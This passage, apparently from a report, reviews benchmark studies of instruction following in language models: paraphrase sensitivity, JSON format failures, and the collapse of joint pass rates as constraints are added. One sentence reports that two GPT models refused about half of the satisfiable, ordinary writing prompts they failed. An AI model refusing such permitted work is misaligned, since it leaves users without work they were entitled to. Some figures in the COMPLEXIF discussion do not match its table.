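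Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B differ in accuracy by less than a point on the original prompts, but the larger model leads by 9 points over all ten versions. This suggests that size, or something that comes with it, helps a model follow reworded instructions beyond raising its accuracy on the original ones.

Larger models were not always more reliable. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 57.1% over all ten versions, slightly below Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3.3 scored 14 points higher than Llama-3.1 with the same number of parameters. Qwen3-14B was more reliable than Qwen3-32B, although it was less accurate on IFEval. The Qwen3 models reasoned before answering and the Llama models did not, which may have helped the smaller Qwen3 models. Size seems to matter most below about 8 billion parameters, and above that training can matter more.

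The effect of rewording also depends on the type of constraint. Averaged over six strong models, including GPT-5 and the 70B Llama, the pass rate on requests for a title fell only from 99.1% to 96.0% when all ten versions had to pass. The rate fell from 79.7% to 38.7% for responses entirely in capitals, and from 92.5% to 56.8% for JSON. GPT-5 passed all ten versions on 52.9% of JSON requests, no better than the average, but IFEval has few JSON prompts, so one more failure would lower that figure by about 6 points.

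### Right answer, wrong format

A model that fails a JSON request might have misunderstood the task, or it might have known the answer but written it in a form that a program cannot read. IFEval++ does not distinguish between the two because it checks only the constraints. Maiti and Chowdhury measured both in a 2026 workshop paper, *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*.

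Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 AG News articles into four topics. One of them, LFM2-8B-A1B, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 8 billion parameters in total and between 1 and 2 billion active per token. The response had to be a JSON object with three fields: the topic, a short quotation supporting it, and three phrases that signal it. The quotation and phrases had to be copied exactly from the article. The researchers wrote this request in four ways and ran each version three times.

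The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four wordings, in percent. A response "contains JSON" if a program can extract a JSON object from it, and is "fully valid" if it also meets every rule about the fields. Topic agreement is the share of articles that got the same topic under the first wording and a reworded version, and the table shows the lowest of the three comparisons.

| Model | Contains JSON | Fully valid | Lowest topic agreement |
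|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.8 to 96.0 | 8.8 to 51.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.9 to 98.6 | 0.7 to 58.0 | 94.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.1 to 88.6 | 0.8 to 15.9 | 20.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct | 84.7 to 98.1 | 12.0 to 34.6 | 91.0 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 96.1 to 98.0 | 9.0 to 26.0 | 92.9 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 95.1 to 98.1 | 34.8 to 46.8 | 95.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 96.0 to 97.5 | 40.8 to 43.5 | 90.8 |
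| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 to 99.2 | 40.2 to 46.5 | 90.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case. It chose the same topic at least 94% of the time, but on two of the wordings it produced readable JSON for less than a third of the articles. When the wording stayed the same, it produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of articles, so chance can't explain the drop. In one response, it correctly labelled an article as sport but listed the three phrases without the square brackets that JSON requires.

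That error may come partly from the paraphrases. Qwen2.5-7B did well on the two wordings that specify a "list" of phrases and badly on the two that don't use that word. Maiti and Chowdhury treat all four as equivalent, but the model may have been reacting to a missing detail. That explanation doesn't fit Llama-3-8B, which failed on one wording that specifies a list and did well on one that doesn't.

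Olmo-3-7B is the only model whose topics seem unstable, but this may also be a format failure, with many responses not stating a topic at all. Its topic was the same across three runs of the first wording for 34.0% of articles, almost exactly the share for which it produced JSON every time (34.7%).

Rewording can also make models lose the requested format when the output should be a single word. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five compact models 150 queries of four types, each with five reworded versions, at temperature zero. Some queries asked for a bare label or a single choice. When these were reworded, the models often answered in conversational prose, and only about 22% of the responses contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as outside the set of allowed answers.

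A parser that searches the prose for the label would therefore not recover most of these responses. Some may still have been right in substance, for example if a model wrote that a reviewer loved the film without using the word "positive". These responses also count less against the models if a rewording dropped the request for a bare label, because prose is then a reasonable reply. Liu and Meng found that the type of task predicted these failures better than the choice of model did.

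Models can lose accuracy under paraphrase for reasons other than format failures. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) enforced the multiple-choice format for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both still lost accuracy when science questions were paraphrased.

### Rewording on frontier models

Both format studies cover only compact models, so they cannot show that small models are worse than large ones at keeping a format. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None has a published size of 8 billion parameters or less. The researchers asked 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, changing only the sentence that stated the requirement.

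The table gives the share of answers with the right length, pooled over eleven of the models. Zhan and colleagues left out the two Gemini models because both scored near zero throughout.

| Wording of the requirement | Answers of the right length (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
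| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7 |

The last wording comes from a second run, where the first wording scored 49.2%. Wording without a negative can also lower compliance. In a comparison of nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the plain version. Compliance can fall even when people find the wording clear. Five people all judged that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet it lowered compliance by 12 points.

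The wording also changed which model looked best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain version and fifth with "Use no word count except N", while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a strict JSON request on six models. Only 13.1% of responses to the plain wording were valid JSON with nothing around it, compared with 20.6% when the request was phrased as something to avoid. IFEval's more lenient check accepts the Markdown code marks that chat models often put around JSON, which may explain much of the difference from the 92.5% above. The 7B and 8B models that Maiti and Chowdhury tested did about as badly on the strict criterion, with at most 15% of responses to any wording containing only JSON. The tasks differ, but adding text around JSON does not seem to be a problem only for small models.

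### Software that reads the output

A small model's reply is useful to a program that parses it only if the answer is correct and the program can read it. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) mainly measure the share of replies that meet both conditions. They test three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on maths problems with answers in JSON, and report a systematic format failure when the prompt has no system message.

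Some failures are easy to fix. Falcon3-7B never returned JSON alone under any of the four wordings, but a program could extract a JSON object from at least 95% of its responses. A stricter parser would have rejected usable answers, as the first-character scorer did in the formatting experiments. Extraction does not fix violations of the field rules, though, and no model in that study gave fully valid responses more than 58% of the time.

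A developer can also check each response and ask again. Dong and colleagues drew several responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them passed the constraint checks. With three tries per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher on reliable@10 than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. The comparison favours the small models, since the 70B model could retry too. A format check also cannot catch a readable but wrong answer. Asking the model beforehand whether it will succeed is little use, since Qwen3-8B's confidence ratings predicted its failures barely better than chance.

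Another option is constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format. This makes the output readable under every wording, but it may change the answer. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and concluded that developers cannot safely assume the answer stays the same. Developers who use constrained decoding with models that small therefore need to measure accuracy again as well as validity.

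## Why does success collapse as constraints are added?

A response succeeds only if it meets every constraint, so even small chances of failure add up as constraints are added. Models also meet each constraint less often when a prompt contains more of them. In the test that varies the number of constraints most carefully, 15 models met about 41% of the constraints in prompts that had eight, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Model size made almost no difference in the one comparison that test allows, between models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

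### The product rule

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability p, and meeting one has no effect on its chance of meeting another. It then meets two constraints with probability p × p, and all k with probability pᵏ. The table applies this rule to two models, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Constraints in the prompt (k) | Joint pass rate if p = 0.95 | Joint pass rate if p = 0.80 | Gap (points) |
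|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 35 |
| 8 | 66% | 17% | 50 |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | 35 |

A 15-point gap between two models on one constraint grows to 50 points on eight. Beyond about nine constraints the gap narrows, because the weaker model is already near zero while the stronger one keeps falling. IFEval has at most three constraints per prompt, so it covers only the start of this range. By the same rule, a model has to meet each constraint 98.7% of the time to meet all eight 90% of the time.

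The product rule assumes that constraint failures are independent, which needs testing. Failures may cluster in the same responses, much as failures on reworded prompts clustered on particular requests, or they may overlap less than chance predicts. With eight constraints, the joint pass rate could be anywhere from 60% to 95% for a per-constraint pass rate of p = 0.95, and from 0% to 80% for p = 0.80.

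### Testing the rule on one model

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives enough detail to test on individual models whether constraints fail independently. It gave ten models 306 requests about short videos, with constraints on the content, format, style and structure of the response. GPT-5.4 met 87.2% of the constraints, and the published failure counts imply about five constraints per request. If it met each of five constraints independently at that rate, it would meet all of them in 50% of its responses, and the measured figure was 52%. Independence also predicts that 75% of its failed responses would break exactly one constraint, close to the measured 74.8%.

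Across all ten models, the joint pass rate fell from 57.1% on requests with two constraints to 7.5% on requests with eight, though only 12 requests had eight. But Gemini-3-Pro did better with five constraints than with four, because the requests with four happened to include harder constraints about what the video shows.

### Keeping the task the same

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of constraints without changing the tasks. It gives each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval one to ten compatible constraints. In tests of ten models, the share of responses that met every constraint fell as the number of constraints rose.

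In one set of results, models met every constraint 57.4% of the time with five constraints and 21.3% with ten. If they had met each individual constraint as often with ten as with five, the product rule would give 33%. Most of the fall therefore comes from multiplication, and the rest from models meeting each constraint less often. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead of a program, the rates were 81.5% and 65.7%, which hid much of the collapse.

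The decline was regular enough to predict from the number of constraints alone. A logistic regression with that single predictor, fitted on prompts with up to nine constraints, predicted the joint pass rate on prompts with ten constraints to within 3 points on average.

The same pattern appears in code generation. When Harada and colleagues added as many as six style rules to Python problems, the share of programs that followed every rule fell, while the share that passed their functional tests stayed fairly stable. On the harder coding tasks in *SWE-IF* (2025), most of the leading models scored below 50% once a request had three or more instructions.

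### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, extended the range to 12. Her Constraint Saturation Evaluation has 36 constraint types, all checked by programs. They include writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a given letter, and starting sentences with letters that spell a word. A program built each prompt in four steps:

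1. It drew k constraint types from the 36.
2. It set their details, such as a word count, from ranges that were the same for every k.
3. It rejected the combination if the constraints could not all hold at once. This removed about 32% of combinations at k = 4 and 98% at k = 12.
4. It shuffled the constraints and added a topic to write about.

Vasileva ran about 4,500 prompts on 15 models from eight families, which produced 369,753 individual checks. For the per-constraint pass rate, she fitted

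rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

On average, models met a single constraint 72% of the time, and each extra constraint lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. At k = 8 the formula gives 40.8%, and the measured rate was 40.7%. Vasileva fitted the formula on prompts with up to eight constraints, and its average error on prompts with nine to twelve constraints was 0.2 points.

The joint pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and below 2% with eleven. Each extra constraint cut it by roughly 31%. Vasileva's fitted curve falls by nearly the same proportion at every step, so it has no threshold, although she calls the decline a phase transition.

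The table shows seven of the 15 models. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which the joint pass rate fell below 50%.

| Model | Per-constraint rate, k = 1 (%) | k = 4 (%) | k = 8 (%) | k = 12 (%) | Joint pass rate, all prompts (%) | Joint rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 64.2 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 49.6 | 6 |
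| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 39.4 | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3 | 73.3 | 50.2 | 23.5 | 31.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 36.3 | 11.6 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 1 |

Success fell below half for 12 of the 15 models at three constraints or fewer. Some of the low scores come from the test set-up. Models had to put their final answer between markers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of its responses. The programs scored the full text of the rest, including the reasoning. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, but Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384. It would have ranked tenth instead of second with the shorter limit.

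### How independent are the failures?

Vasileva measured independence with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if failing one constraint doesn't change the chance of failing the other, and 1 if a model always passes both or fails both. She calculated it for 601 pairs of constraints, comparing only prompts with the same k, and took the median across models. The mean over all pairs was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

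The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. Spelling a word with the first letters of the sentences and writing an exact number of sentences had a coefficient of 0.50, because a model that writes four sentences instead of five breaks both. A trade-off, where meeting one constraint makes the other harder, would give a negative coefficient, but only one pair fell below −0.05.

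Trade-offs do appear among constraints from business writing. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, with 1 to 20 constraints each. Using the given keywords correlated negatively with reaching a target readability score, at −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral-8x7B. Required keywords are often long words, which lower readability. Some of the positive correlations in MOSAIC depend on very few responses. The highest, 0.87 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, is between two constraints that the model broke only two or three times each in about 2,000 responses.

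Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate and that constraints do not interfere with each other. This seems right for specific pairs in her test, but not for constraints in general. The types of constraint in her longer lists were no harder on their own than those in the shorter ones, yet models met each one less often, so something about a longer list makes each constraint harder to meet.

#### Checking the product rule on the pooled figures

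If failures are nearly independent, the product rule should predict the joint pass rate from the per-constraint pass rate. For k = 8 constraints and a per-constraint rate of 0.41, it predicts 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. The measured rate was 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

One reason is that 41% is an average over very unequal models. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none. Their average is 40%, which gives a joint pass rate of 0.40⁸, or 0.07%, for eight constraints. But the first model meets all eight 16.8% of the time and the second never does, so their average joint pass rate is 8.4%. Averaging before multiplying therefore gives too low a rate. Applying the rule to each of Vasileva's 15 models separately and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that.

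Unequal constraints can have the same effect if easy ones tend to appear in the same prompt. Eight constraints that a model meets 90% of the time each give a joint pass rate of 43%, while eight that it meets 10% of the time each give almost zero. If constraints were combined at random, the easy and hard prompts would balance out and the average would still match the product rule. But at k = 8 the program rejected about 82% of combinations as impossible, so the remaining prompts are not random mixtures.

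A single model can also behave like the strong and weak pair if it refuses some prompts and answers others well. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. If a model refuses half of all prompts and meets 80% of the constraints in the rest, its per-constraint rate is about 40% and its joint pass rate is 8.4%, as in the example above. The median across models hides this correlation when only a few models behave this way.

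Even a weak correlation between constraints makes a model more likely to meet all eight. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated yes-or-no outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the joint pass rate from 0.08% to about 0.5%. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the constraints in prompts with six, so the product rule predicts a joint pass rate of 40%, but it passed at least half of those prompts. The product rule explains why success collapses, but a pooled average is a poor predictor of how often a particular model will succeed.

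### Which constraints fail first

Structural and ordering constraints, such as exact counts and sentences in alphabetical order, lost their original pass rate twice as fast as lexical ones, such as including a given word. The table gives eight examples. The last column shows the average share of its original pass rate that each one lost for every constraint added.

| Constraint | Pass rate alone (%) | Average pass rate, k = 1 to 12 (%) | Share lost per added constraint (%) |
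|---|---|---|---|
| Use no word twice | 47 | 28 | 8.5 |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 | 6.5 |
| Start sentences in alphabetical order | 91 | 44 | 6.0 |
| Spell a word with the sentences' first letters | 99 | 50 | 5.8 |
| Include a list with an exact number of items | 99 | 67 | 4.5 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 | 3.5 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 | 3.2 |
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 | 1.1 |

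Vasileva argues that some constraints need tracking throughout the response, while others need only one decision. To use no word twice, a model has to track everything it has written so far, but it can include a required word at any point. She measured this with the difference between a partial-credit score and the strict pass rate. The larger the difference, the faster the constraint decayed (correlation −0.58 with the slope). The correlation is suggestive, but the difference also depends on how each constraint is scored. A response with 48 words instead of 50 earns most of the partial credit, whereas a required word is either present or absent.

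Errors in the checking programs may also exaggerate how fast success on structural constraints falls as constraints are added. An audit found that the sentence splitter counted list items, tables and JSON as sentences. This error marks correct responses wrong mainly when a prompt combines a format constraint with a sentence constraint, which happens more often at high k. Vasileva corrected six of the checkers, but her list of them does not include the one for exact sentence count.

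Models can follow many more rules at once when the rules are very simple. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini replace particular words in meaningless text, with each rule naming one word and its replacement. The model could apply 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy on individual replacements fell below 95%. By the product rule, though, at 95% accuracy a text that needed one replacement for each of 37 rules would be entirely correct only 15% of the time.

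### Does a constraint's place in the list matter?

In Vasileva's test, a constraint's position was barely correlated with its pass rate. The correlation averaged 0.029 in absolute value, and its sign varied with k. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also reports no consistent relationship between the two in lists of up to ten instructions.

Purpura and colleagues found clear position effects in MOSAIC. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on those near the end. The advantage for early constraints may come partly from how the results were averaged. Each position's average covers all prompts long enough to have a constraint there, so the average for the first position includes short lists, while the average for the twentieth includes only the longest.

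Suppose a model's success rate per constraint is 99% in lists of one, falling by one point per added constraint to 80% in lists of 20, and position has no effect. Averaged over all lengths, the model would meet the first constraint 89.5% of the time and the twentieth 80%, which would look like a preference for early constraints. Vasileva avoided this by comparing positions only within lists of the same length.

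The measure cannot explain why three models did better on late constraints, because it biases scores in the opposite direction. The difference may be real, but only about 200 prompts have a twentieth constraint. Gemini and Claude scored very high at position 19 and much lower at position 20, which looks more like noise, or the effect of a few hard constraints, than a steady preference for late constraints.

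Longer lists may also make position matter more. Kutomanov's review describes IFScale, a test that asks models to include between 10 and 500 specified words in a report. Models missed early and late words about equally often in short lists, but missed late words noticeably more often in lists of 150 to 200. The review also covers an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which models did better when the harder constraints came first. Vasileva's test would not detect that effect, because it compares positions without considering which constraint is in each one.

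### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tested three ways of delaying the collapse, each on three models. The first was an instruction to write a plan before answering, compared with a prompt of the same length without that instruction. Planning didn't help, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it. A larger output limit helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose joint pass rate then stayed above half for two more constraints.

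The second showed the model its own response and asked it to check and revise it. This raised the joint pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.5 could then handle one more constraint before its joint pass rate fell below half.

The third drew five responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them passed. If the draws were independent and each had a 20% chance of passing, at least one would pass 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent draws, because a model tended to fail the same prompts on every draw. With five draws, Claude 4.6 Opus's joint pass rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

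Introducing the constraints gradually may work better than stating them all at once. Models in *SWE-IF* followed instructions more often when they edited their code over several turns than when they wrote it in a single turn.

### Larger models in the same test

The two Llama 3.1 models provide the best evidence on size because they share a developer and a generation. Over all prompts, the 70B model had a joint pass rate of 11.6% and the 405B model 12.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The larger model led by 6 points with one constraint but by only 2 points with eight. Both models always put their answers between the markers, so the scoring problem that affected Gemini does not affect this comparison.

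Vasileva concludes that scale does not predict how well a model handles many constraints. Her other examples are weaker because they compare closed models of unpublished size, including one that often left out the markers. The smallest model of known size in her results has 70 billion parameters, so they can't show whether a model with a few billion starts with a lower success rate, declines faster as constraints are added, or both.

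## Do small models lose constraints faster, or only start lower?

Small models start lower, but test results are mixed on whether they also lose constraints faster. With one to three constraints in a conversation, models of 4 and 27 billion parameters keep about the same share of their starting pass rate. When a long document has to meet dozens or hundreds of constraints, weaker models' pass rate on each constraint also falls faster. None of the models in these long-document tests has a published size of 8 billion parameters or less.

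### Two explanations for the same collapse

Suppose again that a large model meets a single constraint 95% of the time and a small one 80% of the time. Under the lower-start explanation, both rates stay the same as the prompt grows, and the product rule alone lowers the small model's joint pass rate to 17% with eight constraints.

If small models lose constraints faster, their pass rate on each constraint also falls as constraints are added. If that rate drops by 5% of its value with each added constraint, it is 56% at eight constraints, and the model meets all eight about 1% of the time.

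Both explanations predict that the small model's joint pass rate collapses with fewer constraints, so joint pass rates alone can't easily distinguish them. Per-constraint pass rates can, because the gap between the small and large models' rates stays constant as constraints are added if the small model only starts lower, and widens if it also loses constraints faster.

### One to three constraints in a conversation

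Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns. They built each task as follows:

1. They took a real request, removed its formatting requirements, and had a language model plan a conversation on the topic.
2. They drew one to three of IFBench's verifiable constraints, put the first in the opening message and put any others in later ones.
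3. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant and wrote up to eight final responses. They kept the task only if at least one response met every constraint.

Each tested model receives the conversation, including the earlier replies, and writes only the final response. A program then checks all the constraints, including those from the first turn.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a joint pass rate of 48.4%. Qwen3.5's rate rose only from 14.8% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 27 billion. The table shows each model's joint pass rate in percent by number of constraints, and its three-constraint rate as a share of its one-constraint rate. For mixture-of-experts models, active parameters are in brackets.

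| Model | Parameters (billions) | One constraint | Two | Three | Share kept with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 19.7 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 22.0 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 30.2 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 (3) | 27.2 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 36% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 32.5 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 38.6 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 31% |
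| GPT-OSS-120b | 117 (5) | 25.5 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unpublished | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unpublished | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 53% |

Most models kept about a third of their one-constraint rate, whether that rate was 16% (Qwen3-32B) or 41% (Claude Opus 4.6). Only the two Gemini models kept about half.

Qwen3.5-27B led the 4B model by 10.5 points with one constraint and 4.2 points with three, but the smaller gap doesn't mean that the 4B model handles multiple constraints better. If two models each keep a third of their pass rate, the gap between them in points also shrinks to about a third. The 27B model's pass rate was 1.5 times the 4B model's with one constraint and 1.6 times with three. The second ratio is uncertain because only 215 tasks had three constraints, of which the 4B model passed 15 and the 27B model passed 24. Allowing for chance, it could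 be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.

The constant share is surprising because the product rule predicts that a weaker model keeps less of its one-constraint rate. A model that meets a single constraint 20% of the time should keep 4% of that rate with three constraints, and one that meets it 40% of the time should keep 16%. Both kept far more, and the weaker one exceeded its prediction by a wider margin.

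### What the solvability filter changes

The filter guarantees that every task is possible, which is useful when constraints are drawn at random. But it also makes one-constraint and three-constraint tasks hard to compare. Suppose the generating model meets each constraint 40% of the time, independently, on each of its eight tries. It would solve 98% of one-constraint tasks at least once, but only 41% of three-constraint tasks. The filter would discard most of the three-constraint tasks, and those it kept would tend to contain easier constraints.

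The per-constraint pass rates fit this account. Qwen3.5-4B met 19.7% of constraints that appeared alone and 29.1% of those that appeared in groups of three. Adding constraints to a prompt is unlikely to make each one easier to meet, so the mix of constraints probably changed. Another cause is that Xu and colleagues used six constraint types only on their own, such as answering with one of four letters and nothing else. They also rebalanced the tasks after filtering, because about 65% had a single constraint.

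The per-constraint rate of Qwen3.5-27B rose less, from 30.2% to 33.5%, so its lead over the 4B model fell from 10.5 points to 4.4. If small models lost constraints faster, the lead should have grown, but a change in the mix of constraints could also have caused it to shrink. The test does rule out that small models fall behind by forgetting early constraints, because pass rates showed no downward trend between four and ten turns, and models met constraints from the first turn as often as later ones.

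The choice of generator also affects the scores. Almost every model did better on the 235 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved than on the 1,010 that GPT-5.4 had solved, by up to 12 points.

### Softer instructions and longer lists

A second set of 1,471 tasks is more informative about model size. It uses instructions that a program can't easily check, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Each task has up to 20 of these instructions, which Xu and colleagues call rubric items. Programs checked about a fifth of the items, and three language models judged the rest. The table compares two sizes of Qwen3.5, with pass rates in percent and gaps in percentage points.

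| Items per task | Joint, 4B | Joint, 27B | Gap | Per item, 4B | Per item, 27B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 86.7 | 3.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 59.6 | 70.5 | 10.9 | 88.1 | 91.3 | 3.2 |
| 7 to 9 | 51.6 | 64.5 | 12.9 | 89.0 | 93.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 to 14 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 11.6 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 3.7 |
| 15 to 20 | 13.9 | 22.2 | 8.3 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 4.3 |

The per-item gap stays at about 4 points however many items a task has. The joint gap widens to nearly 13 points and then narrows, as the product rule predicts for two models with steady but unequal per-item rates. This is good evidence that small models only start lower and don't lose constraints faster, at least for one family of models and instructions of this kind. The last row is weak evidence because it covers only 24 tasks.

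The same rule explains why the joint gap on the format constraints shrinks from the start as constraints are added. The gap widens at first only when both models usually meet each constraint, and neither Qwen model met even half of the format constraints.

### How much reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference than model size in *COMPLEXIF*, as it did in *Inverse IFEval*. The table shows joint pass rates in percent on the format constraints.

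| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.3 | 37.6 |

The 9B model with reasoning beat the 27B model without it. GPT-OSS-120b, which always reasons, scored 12.7% at low effort and 23.1% at high effort. By comparison, increasing model size from 4 to 27 billion parameters without reasoning added about 7 points.

Reasoning multiplied both Qwen models' pass rates by about 1.7, so the larger model's lead grew from 6.3 points to 9.6. These figures pool tasks with one, two and three constraints, so they don't show whether reasoning slows the decline in pass rate as constraints are added or only raises the starting rate.

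The main results exaggerate the gap between open and closed models because the closed models reasoned before answering and the Qwen and Gemma models did not. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the main results (31.5%), although the Qwen run used different sampling settings.

Reasoning raised the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned with greedy decoding, it got stuck in repetitive loops and ran out of tokens on 73% of tasks. Its developer's recommended sampling settings cut this to 2%.

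### Constraints elsewhere in a document

Goldstein and colleagues' LIFT-Bench tests more directly whether small models lose constraints faster. The model writes a document from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. For example, one section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check constraints such as language and word counts, and Gemma 4 31B judges whether the content covers what the prompt asked for.

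A response earns credit for each constraint it meets, and 10% of the score is for following the outline. The score is therefore close to a per-constraint pass rate, so the product rule doesn't lower it.

The documents come in four versions, which Goldstein and colleagues call few, some, many and numerous. Each step adds constraints to the same outlines. To isolate the effect of constraints elsewhere in the document, they compared sections with the same number of constraints of their own and fitted a line to the section scores across the four versions.

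GPT-5 nano lost 5.5 points per step, while the strongest models lost 0.4 to 1.5. GPT-5 nano is a closed model of unpublished size, so the open models are better evidence of how size matters. The table gives each model's average score out of 100 on the tasks with outlines and its loss per step. The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how much one step from the average score reduces the odds of meeting a constraint.

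| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average score | Loss per step (points) | Fall in odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21 (4) | 76 | 3.8 | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 69 | 4.7 | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 (49) | 94 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2,400 (95) | 86 | 1.1 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Unpublished | 59 | 5.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Unpublished | 60 | 2.7 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unpublished | 72 | 1.3 | 6% |
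| Claude Opus 4.8 | Unpublished | 90 | 0.4 | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Unpublished | 96 | 1.5 | 28% |

The two smaller open models lost roughly four to six times as many points per step as the two very large ones. Part of this gap is a ceiling effect like the one on IFEval, because a small loss in points near the top of the scale can be a large proportional rise in a model's failure rate. Measured in odds, the gap between the open models shrinks to about twofold, and GPT-5.5 has the steepest fall in the table.

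The ceiling can't fully explain why some models decline faster than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about the same as Qwen3-32B but lost less than a third as many points per step. GPT-5.4 nano matched GPT-5 nano's average and lost half as many. Starting level and rate of decline are therefore at least partly separate, and training may affect the rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 are also newer than the two smaller open models, so differences between them may reflect about a year of training progress as well as size.

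None of these open models is small by this report's definition, although GPT-OSS-20b has only about 4 billion active parameters. Goldstein and colleagues ran only one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 42 over all ten sets of tasks, compared with 67 for Qwen3-32B. They do not report the loss per step for Qwen2.5-7B.

#### Without an outline, the ranking changes

Two sets of LIFT-Bench tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.5 both averaged 71 on these. GPT-OSS-20b scored 67, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, scored 66.

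The tasks without outlines contain far fewer constraints, which probably helped GPT-5 nano, since its score falls so steeply as the number of constraints grows. Yet these tasks were harder for most models. Among tasks with at most ten constraints, every model except Qwen3.8 scored lower without an outline.

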